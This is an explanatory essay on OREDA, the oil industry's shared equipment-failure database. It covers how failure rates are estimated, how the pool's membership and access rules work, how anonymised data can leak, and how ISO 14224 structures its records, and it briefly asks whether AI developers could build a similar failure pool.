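# OREDA and other shared failure databases among competing firms, and whether AI developers could build one

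## Why competing firms pool failure data

OREDA, short for Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data, is a confidential database of equipment failures that competing oil and gas companies fund and fill together. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, then Norway's offshore safety regulator, started the project in 1981 to collect reliability data on safety equipment. A group of oil companies took over running it in 1983 and, according to OREDA's own history, later widened it to cover operating experience from offshore oil and gas production. When a compressor trips or a valve sticks on one member's platform, the record goes into the database, where the other members can search it. Similar pools, in which several firms share failure records under common rules, cover wind farms, chemical plants and the blowout preventers that seal an oil well in an emergency.

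Although competitors do not usually share repair logs, these companies do because a single company cannot work out the failure rate of much of its equipment from its own records.

### What one company can learn alone

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of operation during which failures could have occurred. For a pump that runs all day, the natural unit is the hour. For a device that sits idle until something goes wrong, analysts often count demands instead, which are the occasions on which the device has to work.

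If a company has run one type of pump for a total of 10,000 hours and had 2 failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.0002 per hour, or one failure per 5,000 hours. Without the operating hours, or exposure, the company couldn't estimate a rate from the failure count, because two failures would mean a bad pump if it had run for 1,000 hours but an excellent one if it had run for a million.

Even when the operating hours are known, two failures give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, two in 10,000 hours give a standard 90% confidence interval of about 0.00004 to 0.00063 per hour for this pump, a nearly eighteenfold range. If nine other companies had the same record with the same pump, the ten together would have 20 failures in 100,000 hours. The estimate would still be 0.0002 per hour, but the interval would narrow to about 0.00013 to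 0.00029, a factor of a little over two. (Real pumps differ from site to site, and the estimator that OREDA uses allows for this.) A company that has seen no failures in its 10,000 hours is hardly better off than one that has seen two, because it can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 0.0003 per hour.

Failure data on safety equipment are even harder to collect, because the equipment is built to fail rarely. Rausand's *Reliability Databases*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, covers the data sheet for a hydraulically operated gate valve on the pipeline into a pressure vessel. For the failure that matters most, "does not close on command", the sheet uses a rate of 1.2 failures per million hours, or about one every 95 years for a single valve. A company with twenty of these valves would wait nearly five years for one such failure, on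 average, and nearly 50 years for ten. Ten companies of that size would together have ten failures in under five years, on average.

OREDA's records also suggest that a single installation has few failures of any one kind. An undated OREDA page lists 39,000 failure records for 17,000 pieces of equipment on 278 installations. That averages about 140 failures per installation, divided among gas turbines, pumps, valves and other equipment, and then among the different ways each can fail.

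### What the rate is for

These numbers are used mainly in probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often a plant will have a given accident and how much harm will follow. The analyst breaks the accident into smaller events and estimates how likely each one is. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one initial fault and branches forward according to whether each safety device works.

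Rausand's valve shows where the failure rate enters. The valve stands open and has to close only when pressure in the vessel exceeds 150 bar, so a fault in it can lie hidden until the next yearly test. A hidden fault will have lasted half a year on average by the time somebody finds it. The chance that the valve is out of action at a random moment is therefore about half the failure rate times the hours between tests:

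½ × 0.0000012 × 8,760 ≈ 0.005

Suppose the pressure exceeds 150 bar once every two years. The valve would then fail to protect the vessel about once in 380 years. Whether this is acceptable depends on the other safeguards against a rupture, which the rest of the tree covers.

The data sheet also lists a rate of 3.3 in a million per hour, from another source, for the same failure of the same kind of valve. With that rate, the same sum gives once in about 140 years. An engineer might well add a second valve to the same plant based on one figure but not the other. In the sheet, Rausand prefers the lower rate because he judges its source more relevant to the case. An analyst can make that judgement only if the source describes its equipment properly.

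### Generic data, priors and posteriors

When a company has little history with an item, it uses generic data, which is failure data from many similar items at other sites, usually in a handbook. Rausand lists three alternatives: the manufacturer's figures from reported failures and in-house tests, the user's own records, and expert opinion, which is often the only source for new technology. Before the first OREDA handbook of 1984, offshore analysts had no authenticated source of failure data for their own installations and borrowed figures from onshore petroleum plants and other industries.

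A company can combine borrowed data with its own, usually through Bayesian statistics. The analyst describes the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, called the prior before the company's own data are included and the posterior afterwards. In the simplest version, the prior works like extra operating experience. Suppose the handbook lists one failure in 10,000 hours for the pump, and the analyst gives this the same weight as one failure actually seen in 10,000 hours. Adding the company's own 2 failures in 10,000 hours makes 3 in 20,000, so the posterior mean is 0.00015 failures per hour, between the handbook's rate and the company's.

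Analysts can disagree about how much weight to give the handbook. If the analyst had given it as much weight as 10 failures in 100,000 hours, the posterior mean would have been 0.00011, and the company's bad luck would barely have affected the estimate. A company with a large record of its own can nearly ignore the handbook. For example, 20 failures in 100,000 hours, combined with the weaker prior, give a posterior mean of 0.00019. Nuclear power faces the same scarcity of data, and *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a manual for this kind of work.

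The generic data in any pool go out of date, and they come from settings that may differ from the user's. Rausand remarks that electronic components develop so fast that generic data on them are out of date almost before publication. To adapt a failure rate to a new setting, Rausand uses a method by Brissaud and colleagues (2010). The analyst picks the few conditions that most affect the item and gives them weights that add up to one. The analyst scores each condition at 1 if it matches the handbook's normal case, lower if it is milder and higher if it is harsher, then multiplies the generic rate by the weighted total.

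In Rausand's example, the item sits under 400 metres of water instead of on an offshore structure, is tested every five years instead of every year, and has had recent design changes. The failure rate rises roughly fourfold, from 2.6 to 10.2 per million hours, and water depth alone accounts for half of the multiplier. But the method does not specify how high to score a harsh condition. Rausand chose 5 for most and 10 for the sea bed, and he asks on the same slide whether such values are reasonable. So much of the final figure is opinion, although the handbook figure it started from was measured. Users of a pool have to guess less when it records more about the conditions in which each item worked.

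### Failures and near misses

A failure is the loss of an item's ability to do its required job. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Either can happen without the other, though people often treat a near miss as a small failure. A valve that sticks during its yearly test has failed without putting anyone in danger. If a crane drops its load a metre from a worker because the rigger tied a bad knot, that is a near miss, even though the crane may have had no faulty part. If the valve sticks while pressure is rising and a relief valve saves the vessel, the event is both a failure and a near miss.

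Equipment failures are easier to count than near misses. A broken valve needs repair whether or not anyone was at risk, so the site will have a work order for it, and usually a record of the valve's hours of service. A near miss is recorded only if somebody notices it and chooses to report it. Its exposure is often unknown too, since few sites count how many loads their cranes lift. A rise in reported near misses can mean that a site has become more dangerous or only that its staff have become more willing to report them.

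Near misses are still useful. Major accidents are too rare for firms to estimate their frequency by counting them, but a near miss shows part of the chain of events that leads to one. The relief valve case, for example, provides evidence for two branches of a risk assessment's event tree.

Partly for these reasons, the records tend to be kept in separate places. Rausand distinguishes failure-event databases from accident and incident databases. The first kind draws on a site's maintenance system and stays closed unless the owner grants access. Authorities and other organisations publish the second kind, often using mandatory reports of serious events. OREDA grew out of maintenance records. *OREDA* (1985), a paper for the Offshore Europe conference in Aberdeen, describes how eight major oil companies made the first handbook, covering about 150 items, from failure and repair records already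 in their files.

### The free-rider problem

Somebody had to organise the exchange, even though the records already existed and every company stood to gain, because each company benefits from the others' data but takes on work and risk by sharing its own. It has to go through its repair logs and translate them into common categories. Its list of failures could also be awkward for it if a regulator, an injured worker's lawyer or a customer saw it. Sharing the data also helps rivals. OREDA itself recommends its data as a way to cut maintenance and life-cycle costs in a "very competitive environment".

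In the pump example, a company that reads the other nine companies' records but withholds its own still has all twenty failures to work with, including the two in its own files. Contributing therefore does nothing to improve its estimate. Economists call such a company a free rider. If all ten companies withhold their records for this reason, the pool stays empty, and each is left with two failures and an eighteenfold range in its estimate.

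The usual remedy is a reciprocity rule, which gives companies access to the shared data only if they contribute their own. A company that withholds its two failures then cannot see the other eighteen. OREDA gives database access only to member companies and, temporarily, to contractors working for them. A reciprocity rule can make a company contribute something, but it cannot by itself make the company contribute its worst failures or describe them honestly. A member that submits only its more favorable records will lower the failure rates everyone sees. Published handbooks also weaken the rule, because outsiders can buy them to get the averages.

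Any shared failure database has to settle four questions, and they are the ones to ask of each case:

1. Who contributes? This fixes how much exposure the pool covers, and whether its members resemble one another enough for their rates to be comparable.
2. What is counted? The answer has to cover the hours or demands as well as the failures.
3. Who may see it? Members will write more freely for each other than for the public or a regulator, though the public may have the stronger interest in reading.
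4. What happens to those who do not contribute? They may lose access, break a law, or suffer nothing at all.

The same questions now arise for companies that develop advanced AI systems, because estimates of the harm those systems might do rest largely on expert guesses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate risk much as a plant engineer would, from how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much damage it then does. They can use historical rates for the risk without AI. For the risk AI adds, they ask experts to estimate each number from an AI model's test scores, "given the paucity of historical data", and they judge reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

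In a structured procedure, the experts estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again, and each gives a range as well as a best guess. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) reports findings from experimental psychology that simply asking a person for a probability does not produce an accurate one. People drift towards figures they have already given, overrate events that are easy to remember, and may have a stake in the answer. This procedure can reduce these errors, but it cannot supply the missing failure counts. Murray and colleagues contrast their own field with American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must by rule occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

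## OREDA: members, rules and access since 1981

Over more than forty years, OREDA's members have developed rules on who must contribute data, who may see it and what happens to a company that stops delivering it. Under the last of these rules, the French oil company Total faced losing records in 2014 that other members had already shared with it.

### From a regulator's project to a company

Sources give different start dates for OREDA, probably because it began twice, under the regulator in 1981 and under the oil companies in 1983. In 2017 Nicolas Clavé, then a reliability specialist at Total and deputy chairman of OREDA's steering committee, gave 1983 in *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA) collection*. His 2022 talk, *Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA®)*, gives 1981, as does the Journal of Petroleum Technology article *DNV GL Digital Platform Offers 40 Years Reliability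 Data*. The idea may be older, since *Status of the OREDA Project* (Leroy, 1986) cites an April 1980 conference paper on a reliability data bank for offshore installations.

For its first four decades, OREDA was a joint industry project, funded and steered jointly by several companies under contract. It now has its own British company, incorporated on 24 November 2023 according to the UK register of companies (Companies House, *Company Overview for OREDA (15306943)*). That was about five weeks before phase XV of the project began, although OREDA's timeline places the incorporation within that phase.

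The company is not-for-profit and limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a fixed sum, usually a token one, if it closes. They set its strategy and their employees serve as its directors, so the regulator that started the project has no seat on the board.

OREDA works in phases. At the start of each phase, the members and the project manager choose which types of equipment to collect data on, taking requests from users and equipment makers. OREDA says a phase normally lasts two to three years, though according to its own table each of the first three lasted four. The membership figures below come from that table up to 2020, and after that from Clavé's 2022 talk and OREDA's lists of representatives in 2026. "Subsea" equipment is on the sea bed, and "topside" equipment is above the water.

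| Phase | Years | Members | Developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1981–84 | 8 | First handbook |
| II | 1985–88 | 7 | Guideline for data collection; first software |
| III | 1989–92 | 10 | Second handbook; first cooperation with equipment makers |
| III–IV | 1993 | 10 | Cost-benefit study |
| IV | 1994–96 | 10 | First data on preventive maintenance |
| V | 1997–99 | 10–11 | Third handbook; international standard based on OREDA |
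| VI | 2000–01 | 10 | More emphasis on subsea equipment |
| VII | 2002–03 | 8 | Fourth handbook |
| VIII | 2004–05 | 9 | Gassco joins |
| IX | 2006–08 | 9 | Continuation of phase VII |
| X | 2009–11 | 8–10 | Fifth handbook; GdF Suez and Petrobras join |
| XI | 2012–14 | 8–10 | Quality review of the existing database; work on the sixth handbook |
| XII | 2015–17 | 8 | New web shop |
| XIII | 2018–20 | 7 | Online access through OREDA@Cloud |
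| XIV | 2021–23 | 7 (December 2022) | Modec joins |
| XV | 2024–26 | 6 (February 2026), 5 (June 2026) | British company; lower-carbon equipment added to the scope |

Gassco, which operates Norway's gas pipelines, joined OREDA as an "associated member", as did GdF Suez and Petrobras. By 2017 Clavé listed all three simply as members. The label has since changed meaning, and associate members are now typically equipment suppliers.

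Membership has shrunk since the late 1990s. In March 2017 Clavé listed eight companies: BP, Engie (the former GdF Suez), Eni, Gassco, Petrobras, Shell, Statoil and Total. *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection* (Eisinger and Clavé, May 2018) gave the same list without Shell, and neither talk explains why Shell left. By December 2022 Engie, which had sold its oil and gas production business, had also left, and the Brazilian arm of Modec, which operates floating production vessels, had joined.

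Modec was also on the list only briefly. In February 2026 OREDA named six representatives, from BP, Eni, Equinor (formerly Statoil), Gassco, Petrobras and TotalEnergies (formerly Total). By June the list was down to five, with nobody from Eni. Eni may have left OREDA or may only have been between representatives.

### Who runs it

A steering committee has long made the main decisions. Each member company has one representative and one deputy on it, so Gassco has as many seats as BP. The committee met twice a year in 2017, and by 2022 it held two meetings in person and monthly video calls. Specialists from the member companies serve in work groups under the committee. Clavé listed three in 2017, covering subsea equipment, methods and "downstream" equipment, such as refinery equipment. In 2026 OREDA still described the steering committee and work groups as part of its governance, alongside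 the new company's board.

The members leave the daily work to an outside project manager. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, had the role first, followed by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and then DNV again. A firm called OPRAL has had it since 2024. The project manager looks after the budget, the contracts and the company's legal duties, and directs the software supplier.

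The project manager also keeps members from seeing each other's raw data. Each company collects its own records, using its own staff or a specialist contractor, and does a first check before sending them to the project manager. The project manager checks them more thoroughly, anonymises them and releases them into the common database. A member can therefore submit an embarrassing record without showing it to competitors under its own name, but it has to trust the project manager, who knows where every record came from.

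OPRAL manages OREDA, but its predecessor, DNV, still hosts the database. OREDA's *Privacy Policy* states that the database and its user accounts are on DNV's online platform, Veracity. DNV also sells the public subscriptions there.

### What members pay

Members provide both money and data. The annual fee, which OREDA calls nominal, goes into a common fund for administration, technical support and database maintenance. Subscriptions from outsiders help cover the same costs. The existing members decide unanimously what a company pays to belong, based on when it joins and how much it contributes. OREDA says the cost to each member falls as membership grows.

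Each member's larger obligation is to supply records from its own operations that follow OREDA's guidelines and meet a minimum quality and volume. An applicant therefore has to show the project manager what it operates and what reliability data it has, and a company without usable maintenance records can't join by offering a larger fee.

Newcomers also owe a late fee, normally in both data and money, for access to what the others collected before they joined. Without it, a company could let its competitors fund four decades of collection, then join in the year it needed the results and pay for only that year. The fee doesn't have to cover the whole difference to discourage waiting, and if the members set it too high, they lose the newcomer's fresh data and its share of the running costs.

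### Total's debt

In a 2017 talk, Clavé described how OREDA's rules applied to Total, which was already a member. In phase XI (2012–2014), Statoil provided a data set on Total's behalf, under an agreement between the two companies and OREDA. In phase XII (2015–2017), Total had to deliver its own data and compensate Statoil with data. If it missed either obligation, it would have to leave the project and would lose access to the data from both phases.

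Statoil's help kept the database supplied and kept Total in OREDA, but Total still had to meet its obligation. The agreement also gave Statoil a stronger hold on Total than a private loan would have, because if Total had defaulted, it would have lost access to every member's data for those phases as well as Statoil's goodwill.

Total's managers decided to stay in OREDA and asked for an internal collection process that would, within two years, produce enough data to cover at least six years of commitment. The years measure how much data a member owes, so a company can deliver several years' worth at once. Clavé does not explain the six-year figure, but it matches two three-year phases, one owed to Statoil and one for Total itself.

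Clavé's team limited the task to a few types of equipment so that it would have to deal with few people. It chose types that ranked high in OREDA's "value model", which the members agree at the start of each phase and which ranks equipment by how much they want data on it. The team worked with the subsidiaries that had the best maintenance and reporting.

The team chose 36 topside machines: 14 compressors and 22 electricity generators, each driven by a gas turbine. The turbines counted as separate items, which made 72. The team also chose about 100 subsea "Christmas trees", the valve assemblies that sit on top of a well and control its flow. The records covered about four years of operation on average, or roughly 290 item-years on the topside and 400 under water.

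Someone filled in an Excel file for each item, about 170 in all, and a trainee wrote a macro that converted the files to OREDA's format. The plan allowed 72 working days in each of 2015 and 2016, plus about €20,000 for visits to subsidiaries. This is a small commitment for a large oil company, but Clavé's figures are a budget and may not include the time that subsidiary staff spent finding the records.

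The result was worth 12 years of commitment, twice the minimum. Total kept its place, and Clavé was chairman of the steering committee by May 2018. However, he did not describe the collection as easy, since the standard behind OREDA's format requires many details about each item, especially for underwater equipment, and an analysis of every failure, including minor ones. He thought the Excel method suited a few types of equipment but was not a long-term solution for all of them.

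The case also shows a weakness in measuring contributions by volume. Total met its target by drawing on the subsidiaries that kept the best records and choosing equipment partly because its records were easy to get. Those subsidiaries may also maintain their machines better than the rest of the company, in which case the failure rates in the pool will be lower than Total's true average. But sites with poor reporting would have missed failures, so leaving them out could have made the data more accurate. Other members can't tell from the delivered records alone which effect is larger.

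### Who can see what

Until recently, outsiders who wanted OREDA's figures bought its handbook, which went through six editions between 1984 and 2015. Online access through OREDA@Cloud has now replaced the handbook, according to OREDA's *Standards & publications*. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *OREDA, SATODEV and DNV GL collaborate over reliability data* announced the change in 2019. SATODEV, a French firm, built the software. OREDA now has four ways to access its data.

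| Who | What they can see | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| Company members | The whole database, with every search filter | Data, an annual fee and, if new, a late fee |
| Contractors working for a member | Up to the whole database, for that member's work only | A signed confidentiality agreement |
| Associate members (equipment makers) | A subset, with more filters than subscribers get | A cooperation agreement and work with the members on their equipment |
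| Subscribers to OREDA@Cloud | Selected topside and subsea data from recent phases | £305 a year for topside or subsea, £505 for both |

OREDA's *Offshore & onshore reliability data* gives indicative subscriber prices for a single user, excluding VAT. OREDA converts them to about $410 and $680 at March 2026 exchange rates. A company can buy several subscriptions at a discount, or one that covers all its staff.

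The arrangement for equipment makers is closer to a trade. OREDA's *Associate members* lists feedback on how their products perform in service, compared with the industry standard, among the benefits they receive. Makers may struggle to get this information elsewhere because they often lose track of products after selling them. They also get OREDA's equipment definitions, accounts for all their employees and direct contact with the oil companies' representatives. In return, the oil companies hope to buy more reliable equipment. OREDA has worked formally with four subsea suppliers (Aker Solutions, FMC Technologies, GE and OneSubsea), and in 2026 it had three subsea associate members.

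The subscriptions leave a gap in the reciprocity rule, much as the handbook did. For £505, probably about the cost of a day or two of an engineer's time, a company that contributes no data can see figures that Total had to set aside 72 days a year to help produce. It can't buy the full database, the full set of filters or a say in which equipment comes next. Those matter more to an engineer who needs the record of one kind of compressor in one kind of service than to one who needs only a typical failure rate.

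OREDA also bars people who lose access to the database from using or citing data they extracted until they have been without access for ten years. Read literally, this means that if an engineer puts an OREDA failure rate into a safety study and the subscription then lapses, the engineer may not use that figure again for ten years.

This discourages members from leaving, because a company can't download everything, resign and keep working from its copy. By the end of the ten years, much of the copy will describe equipment that nobody buys any more. The rule is probably hard to police inside a company's own files, but it would be easier to enforce against a published study or safety report that cites OREDA by name.

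### What anonymising hides

Anonymised data omit the names of the contributing company and site, but OREDA's records contain many other details. They describe each item's technical features, including information about its manufacturer, and its operating and environmental conditions. They also give the date, cause and effect of each failure. People who know the industry may recognise an unusual machine in an unusual place from these details alone.

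Totals are safer than single records, but they can still give a company away. Suppose that two companies, A and B, contribute data on the same kind of pump, and the pool publishes only the sum:

- The pool has 20 failures in 300,000 hours.
- A knows that its own share is 6 failures in 200,000 hours.
- A subtracts, and finds that B had 14 failures in 100,000 hours.

A now knows that B's failure rate is 0.00014 per hour, nearly five times its own rate of 0.00003. B can do the same calculation and learn A's figures exactly, though outsiders cannot work out either company's figures from the published total.

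With a third contributor, C, A can subtract its own data and get only the sum for B and C. If C had 4 failures in 100,000 hours, A sees 18 failures in 200,000 hours and can't tell how many were B's. But if A and B share their own figures with each other, they can work out C's. If C ran its pumps for only 2,000 hours, nearly all of that sum is B's. And if the sum contains no failures, A knows that B and C each had none.

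Subtracting one total from another can also reveal a member's record, even if each total is safe on its own. Suppose the pool has 24 failures in 400,000 hours one year and 33 in 450,000 the next, and only B sent in new data. Anybody who knows that, including a subscriber with no pumps, can work out that B had 9 failures in 50,000 hours. Search filters can expose a record in the same way. If only one member uses pumps from a certain maker, the total for all pumps minus the total for all other makers' pumps is that member's record. A rule that every total must cover at least three companies would stop the simplest case, but not these.

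A pool could publish the failure rate without the hours, so that A could no longer subtract its own figures. But users need the hours to judge how far to trust the rate, so the data would be much less useful to them. Removing details about the conditions would also make the data less useful, because an engineer needs them to judge whether somebody else's pump resembles his own.

OREDA is more exposed to this than its number of members suggests. Members can search individual records, so when there are only two contributors, A can set aside its own records and read B's without any arithmetic. Members also don't all contribute every kind of equipment. Total's delivery for phase XII covered only gas turbines, the machines they drive, and Christmas trees. With five to eight members, some kinds of equipment may well have only one or two contributors in a phase. OREDA's published conditions set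 a minimum quality and volume for data but include no minimum number of contributors.

Members probably accept this because an identified record would do them limited harm. Most of the equipment comes from outside suppliers, so a failure often reflects on the maker at least as much as on the operator, and oil companies do not compete by advertising the reliability of their compressors. They also have a contract with one another, and each could do to the others what they could do to it. Inside OREDA, then, confidentiality rests mostly on the agreement between members, and anonymising mainly protects them from outsiders. (Competition law sets limits of its own on what rivals may exchange.)

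### Why it has lasted, and where it is under strain

In 2018 Eisinger and Clavé, OREDA's project manager and chairman, gave "No real good alternatives" as a reason for using its data. They added that data on a company's own equipment would often be better but rarely exist. Both had an interest in saying so. Total's conduct is better evidence, because in 2014 its managers chose to do two years of extra work rather than leave OREDA.

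Besides failure rates, Clavé's reasons for staying included that Total could compare its own equipment with everybody else's, use OREDA's software for its own records and talk regularly to reliability experts at other large oil companies. Total's maintenance, safety and subsea engineers all used the data, so leaving would have affected several departments.

The archive itself may be the main reason members stay. A rival pool could copy the rules in a few months, but it would need decades to collect as many operating hours. Members who leave also lose access and fall under the ten-year rule. The phases help too, because members can change what they collect every few years without renegotiating the whole project.

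The fall in membership is the clearest sign of strain. A drop from ten members to five doubles each member's share of any fixed cost that subscribers don't cover. It also leaves fewer companies to supply new data and makes it easier to guess which company a record came from. Some of the decline comes from changes in the industry, such as Engie's sale of its oil business, and the remaining members include some of the largest offshore operators. Still, the 2026 membership lists were shorter than Clavé's, even though he announced in December 2022 that new members were joining.

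The database also appears to have grown slowly. Clavé reported about 18,000 topside units in 2017 and about 18,500 in 2022, a rise of under 3% in nearly six years. Subsea units rose faster, from about 2,500 to about 3,000. These are rounded net figures, so additions could have been larger if the project also removed old records.

The slow growth seems to reflect a modest pace that the members agreed to and kept. Total's 172 items counted for 12 years of commitment, or about 14 items a year. If the other members owed similar amounts, seven companies would add about 100 items a year, or nearly 600 between the two talks. The combined topside and subsea count rose by about 1,000 over the same period. The comparison is rough because the value model gives different equipment different weights. The topside count has since passed 20,500 with the phase XIV data.

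OREDA's success has also caused technical problems. In 2022 Clavé warned that ordinary laptops would soon be too limited to download and handle the database, and said that users had recurring connection problems. A web application was due to replace the desktop software in January 2023.

OREDA's published timeline ends with Phase XV, in December 2026. The new company's legal form doesn't tie it to a phase, so it can continue after that. For a sixteenth phase, the members would have to agree on a new list of equipment and on how much data each must contribute. OREDA has been looking for data on lower-carbon equipment, which could bring in members from outside oil and gas. These new members would have few old records of their own to offer in exchange for joining late, and less use for forty years of data on gas turbines.

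## OREDA: what is recorded and how it is checked

OREDA's members will use the same three kinds of record for whatever equipment they choose to cover in their next phase. An inventory record describes one piece of equipment, a failure record one failure, and a maintenance record one repair or service. OREDA's guideline for filling them in is internal, but the international standard ISO 14224, which grew out of it, is public and describes the same records. Most of the field names below come from the standard.

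### One failure in three records

Suppose a platform has two gas compressors, A and B, each driven by a gas turbine and able to handle all the platform's gas. In March a vibration sensor on A breaks and raises a false alarm. The control system stops A, B takes over, and the platform keeps exporting gas. Two days later a spare sensor arrives from shore, a technician fits it, and A is ready to run again.

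The company wrote A's inventory record before any of this happened. It gives A's tag number, platform, manufacturer and model, and classifies A as a centrifugal compressor for gas export. The Standardization Administration of China's *石油天然气工业 设备可靠性和维修数据的采集与交换* (2006), the Chinese version of the standard's first edition, has over twenty more fields for a compressor, including its discharge pressure, number of stages and type of shaft seal. Other fields cover spare capacity and the harshness of the surroundings. The record also gives the start and end dates of data collection on A, the hours A ran in that period and, if possible, how often it started.

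The failure record gives A's tag number, the date and the failure mode, meaning how the failure showed itself (here, "spurious stop"). It also gives the severity and the effect on production, in this case none. It lists the fault under A's control and monitoring system and, within that, the sensor. Other fields cover the physical process behind the failure, the circumstances that led to it and how the crew noticed it.

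The maintenance record refers to the failure record and gives the date, the type of work, the hours worked by each trade, how long the job took and how long A was out of action. The last two can differ a good deal, and in this case the job might have taken three hours and the outage fifty.

If the crew also services B that month, the maintenance record attaches to B's inventory record, because B has no failure record. Routine servicing is one reason OREDA had more maintenance records (73,000) than failure records (39,000).

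### Equipment that never fails

B needs an inventory record even if it runs for ten years without a fault, because its hours are part of the exposure. A database of failure reports alone would leave out those hours.

A data set in *Down Time Terms and Information Used for Assessment of Equipment Reliability* (Selvik and Ford, 2017) shows how much this can matter. It covers 375 subsea control modules, which operate valves on the sea bed, and records 255 failures in 14.4 million hours of service. Those failures can have involved at most 255 modules, so at least 120 never failed. If all the modules had served equally long, those 120 would account for nearly a third of the hours.

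The failure rate is about 18 per million hours with every module included, and would be at least 26 without the 120 that had no failures. These are not real failure rates, because Selvik and Ford altered the OREDA data for confidentiality. The error from leaving out such modules would be larger for more reliable equipment, because more of the units would have no failures.

### Classes, parts and boundaries

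OREDA classifies equipment using an agreed taxonomy. All compressors form one equipment class, and each compressor is one equipment unit. Each unit is divided into subunits, and each subunit into maintainable items, the smallest parts that a crew would normally repair or replace. A compressor has six subunits: power transmission, the compressor itself, control and monitoring, lubrication, shaft seals, and a miscellaneous group. ISO 14224 places these levels in a longer hierarchy that runs from the whole industry down to single parts.

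A complete failure record describes the same event at more than one level. Selvik (2014), in *Collection and exchange of reliability and maintenance data for equipment*, distinguishes three terms that people easily confuse:

- The failure mode belongs to the whole unit. A stopped when it should have kept running.
- The failure mechanism belongs to the part. The sensor's wiring may have corroded.
- The failure cause is what allowed that to happen, such as a badly sealed cable joint.

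A risk analyst mostly needs the mode, while an engineer who wants to prevent the next failure needs the mechanism and the cause.

Each class also has a boundary, which determines which failures are recorded under it. The turbine that drives compressor A is outside A's boundary because gas turbines are a separate class. If the turbine and compressor share a lubrication system, the first edition of the standard normally assigns its failures to the compressor. Instruments are inside the boundary if they are mounted on the unit or specifically control it, but the platform's general control system is outside. Adding the compressor's failure rate to the turbine's therefore counts each failure once. If one of the rates came from a source with different boundaries, the sum could count the lubrication system's failures twice or leave them out.

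### What counts as a failure

According to Eisinger and Clavé, OREDA counts as a failure anything that ends or degrades an item's ability to do its job. A fault in only part of an item counts if the item has to stop for repair. OREDA also counts faults in safety and monitoring devices, and faults that a crew finds during an inspection, a test or routine maintenance and has to repair.

Time out of service for planned maintenance does not count as a failure, and neither does a shutdown that has an outside cause or after which nobody finds a physical fault. As a working rule, a shutdown counts as a failure only if there is a record of maintenance.

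Small changes to the example show where the line falls:

- If the crew had replaced the sensor during a planned overhaul because of its age, there would be no failure record.
- If the crew had found it dead during the same overhaul, there would be one.
- If A had stopped because the export pipeline closed, there would be none.
- If A had stopped for no apparent reason and restarted without repair, there would again be none.

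Because of the last two cases, OREDA's rate for spurious stops is lower than the rate at which compressors actually stop unexpectedly. This suits comparisons between makes of compressor, since a closed pipeline is not a fault in the compressor. But an analyst estimating how often a platform will lose its gas exports has to add stops with outside causes from another source.

### How bad a failure was

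OREDA grades each failure in one of three severity classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example for a compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The unit loses its function at once and completely | A broken sensor stops the compressor |
| Degraded | The unit still works, but not as well as it should | Dirt on the impellers reduces the flow of gas |
| Incipient | Something is wrong, but it does not yet affect the function | A bearing vibrates more than it used to, with normal output |

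A failure's severity grade depends only on its effect within the unit's boundary. Compressor A's failure is therefore critical, even though compressor B took over and the platform lost no production. The same failure would get the same grade on a platform with no spare compressor, so the two records are comparable. A separate field records the difference in production.

Deciding whether a failure is critical or degraded can take judgement. In ISO's *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* (2015), a draft of the standard's current edition, "critical" includes failures after which the unit could run a little longer but the crew has to begin shutting it down immediately. Repair of a degraded failure can usually wait, though the failure may become critical in time. A cautious crew that stops a vibrating machine at once may therefore record a critical failure where a less cautious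 crew would record a degraded one.

### The checks, in order

Quality control starts before data collection, when the members choose and rank equipment classes for a phase and narrow each class by design and by features such as power range. These choices can leave gaps for years. The members concentrated on subsea equipment in the phases before the 2009 handbook, so OREDA had no new compressor data to add. The data on all 131 compressors in that edition came from phases IV and V, so the newest records were about ten years old.

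Each member then collects its own data. ISO 14224's first edition recommends checking beforehand that the site's files hold the necessary information, confirming installation dates, testing the collection method on a small scale and training the collectors. The main source is usually the site's maintenance management system. Some members have software that copies records from it directly, while Total used Excel files.

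The collector enters most facts as codes from a fixed list. Software can search codes and reject invalid ones, which it can't do reliably with free text. A short list is too vague to be useful, but a long one slows people down, and they stop using all of it. The standard therefore includes a remarks field, which also lets a checker compare the code with what the technician wrote.

After collection, the member checks the data for inconsistencies, wrong codes and implausible patterns. The project manager then compares the data with the guideline before releasing them.

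*Practical experience with a data collection project* (Sandtorv, Hokstad and Thompson, 1996) describes roughly the first fifteen years of OREDA. Selvik and Ford cite its finding that quality checks on various items showed wrong interpretation or coding in 39% of cases. That figure describes the data that went into the checks, so released data should be better, though nobody seems to have published an error rate for them. The figure is also thirty years old and predates the international standard.

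Checks on submitted records cannot find failures that nobody recorded. The project manager may notice that one company's pumps seem unusually reliable, but would need the company's own maintenance files to find out why.

### From internal guideline to ISO 14224

OREDA produced its first data-collection guideline in phase II, between 1985 and 1988. In 1993 it began to promote its approach as a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and ISO issued the first edition of ISO 14224 in 1999. The timeline on OREDA's website correctly places the first edition in phase V, but the site's history page dates the standard to 2006 and its list of common questions dates it to 2016, which are the years of the second and third editions.

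The second edition of ISO's *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* appeared in December 2006 and remained in force until September 2016, when the third edition replaced it. ISO confirmed the third edition as current in 2022. In his 2017 talk, Clavé said that the first edition started "more or less" from OREDA's guideline. Its introduction also credits WellMaster, a similar project for equipment inside wells.

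The later editions of *ISO 14224* are more precise. The first had only two severity classes, critical and non-critical. The second divided non-critical failures into degraded and incipient, giving the three classes that OREDA uses now. According to Selvik and Isaksen (2016), the second edition contained 51 definitions and the third has 98. A company that followed the first edition can't now separate its degraded failures from its incipient ones without going back to the original repair notes.

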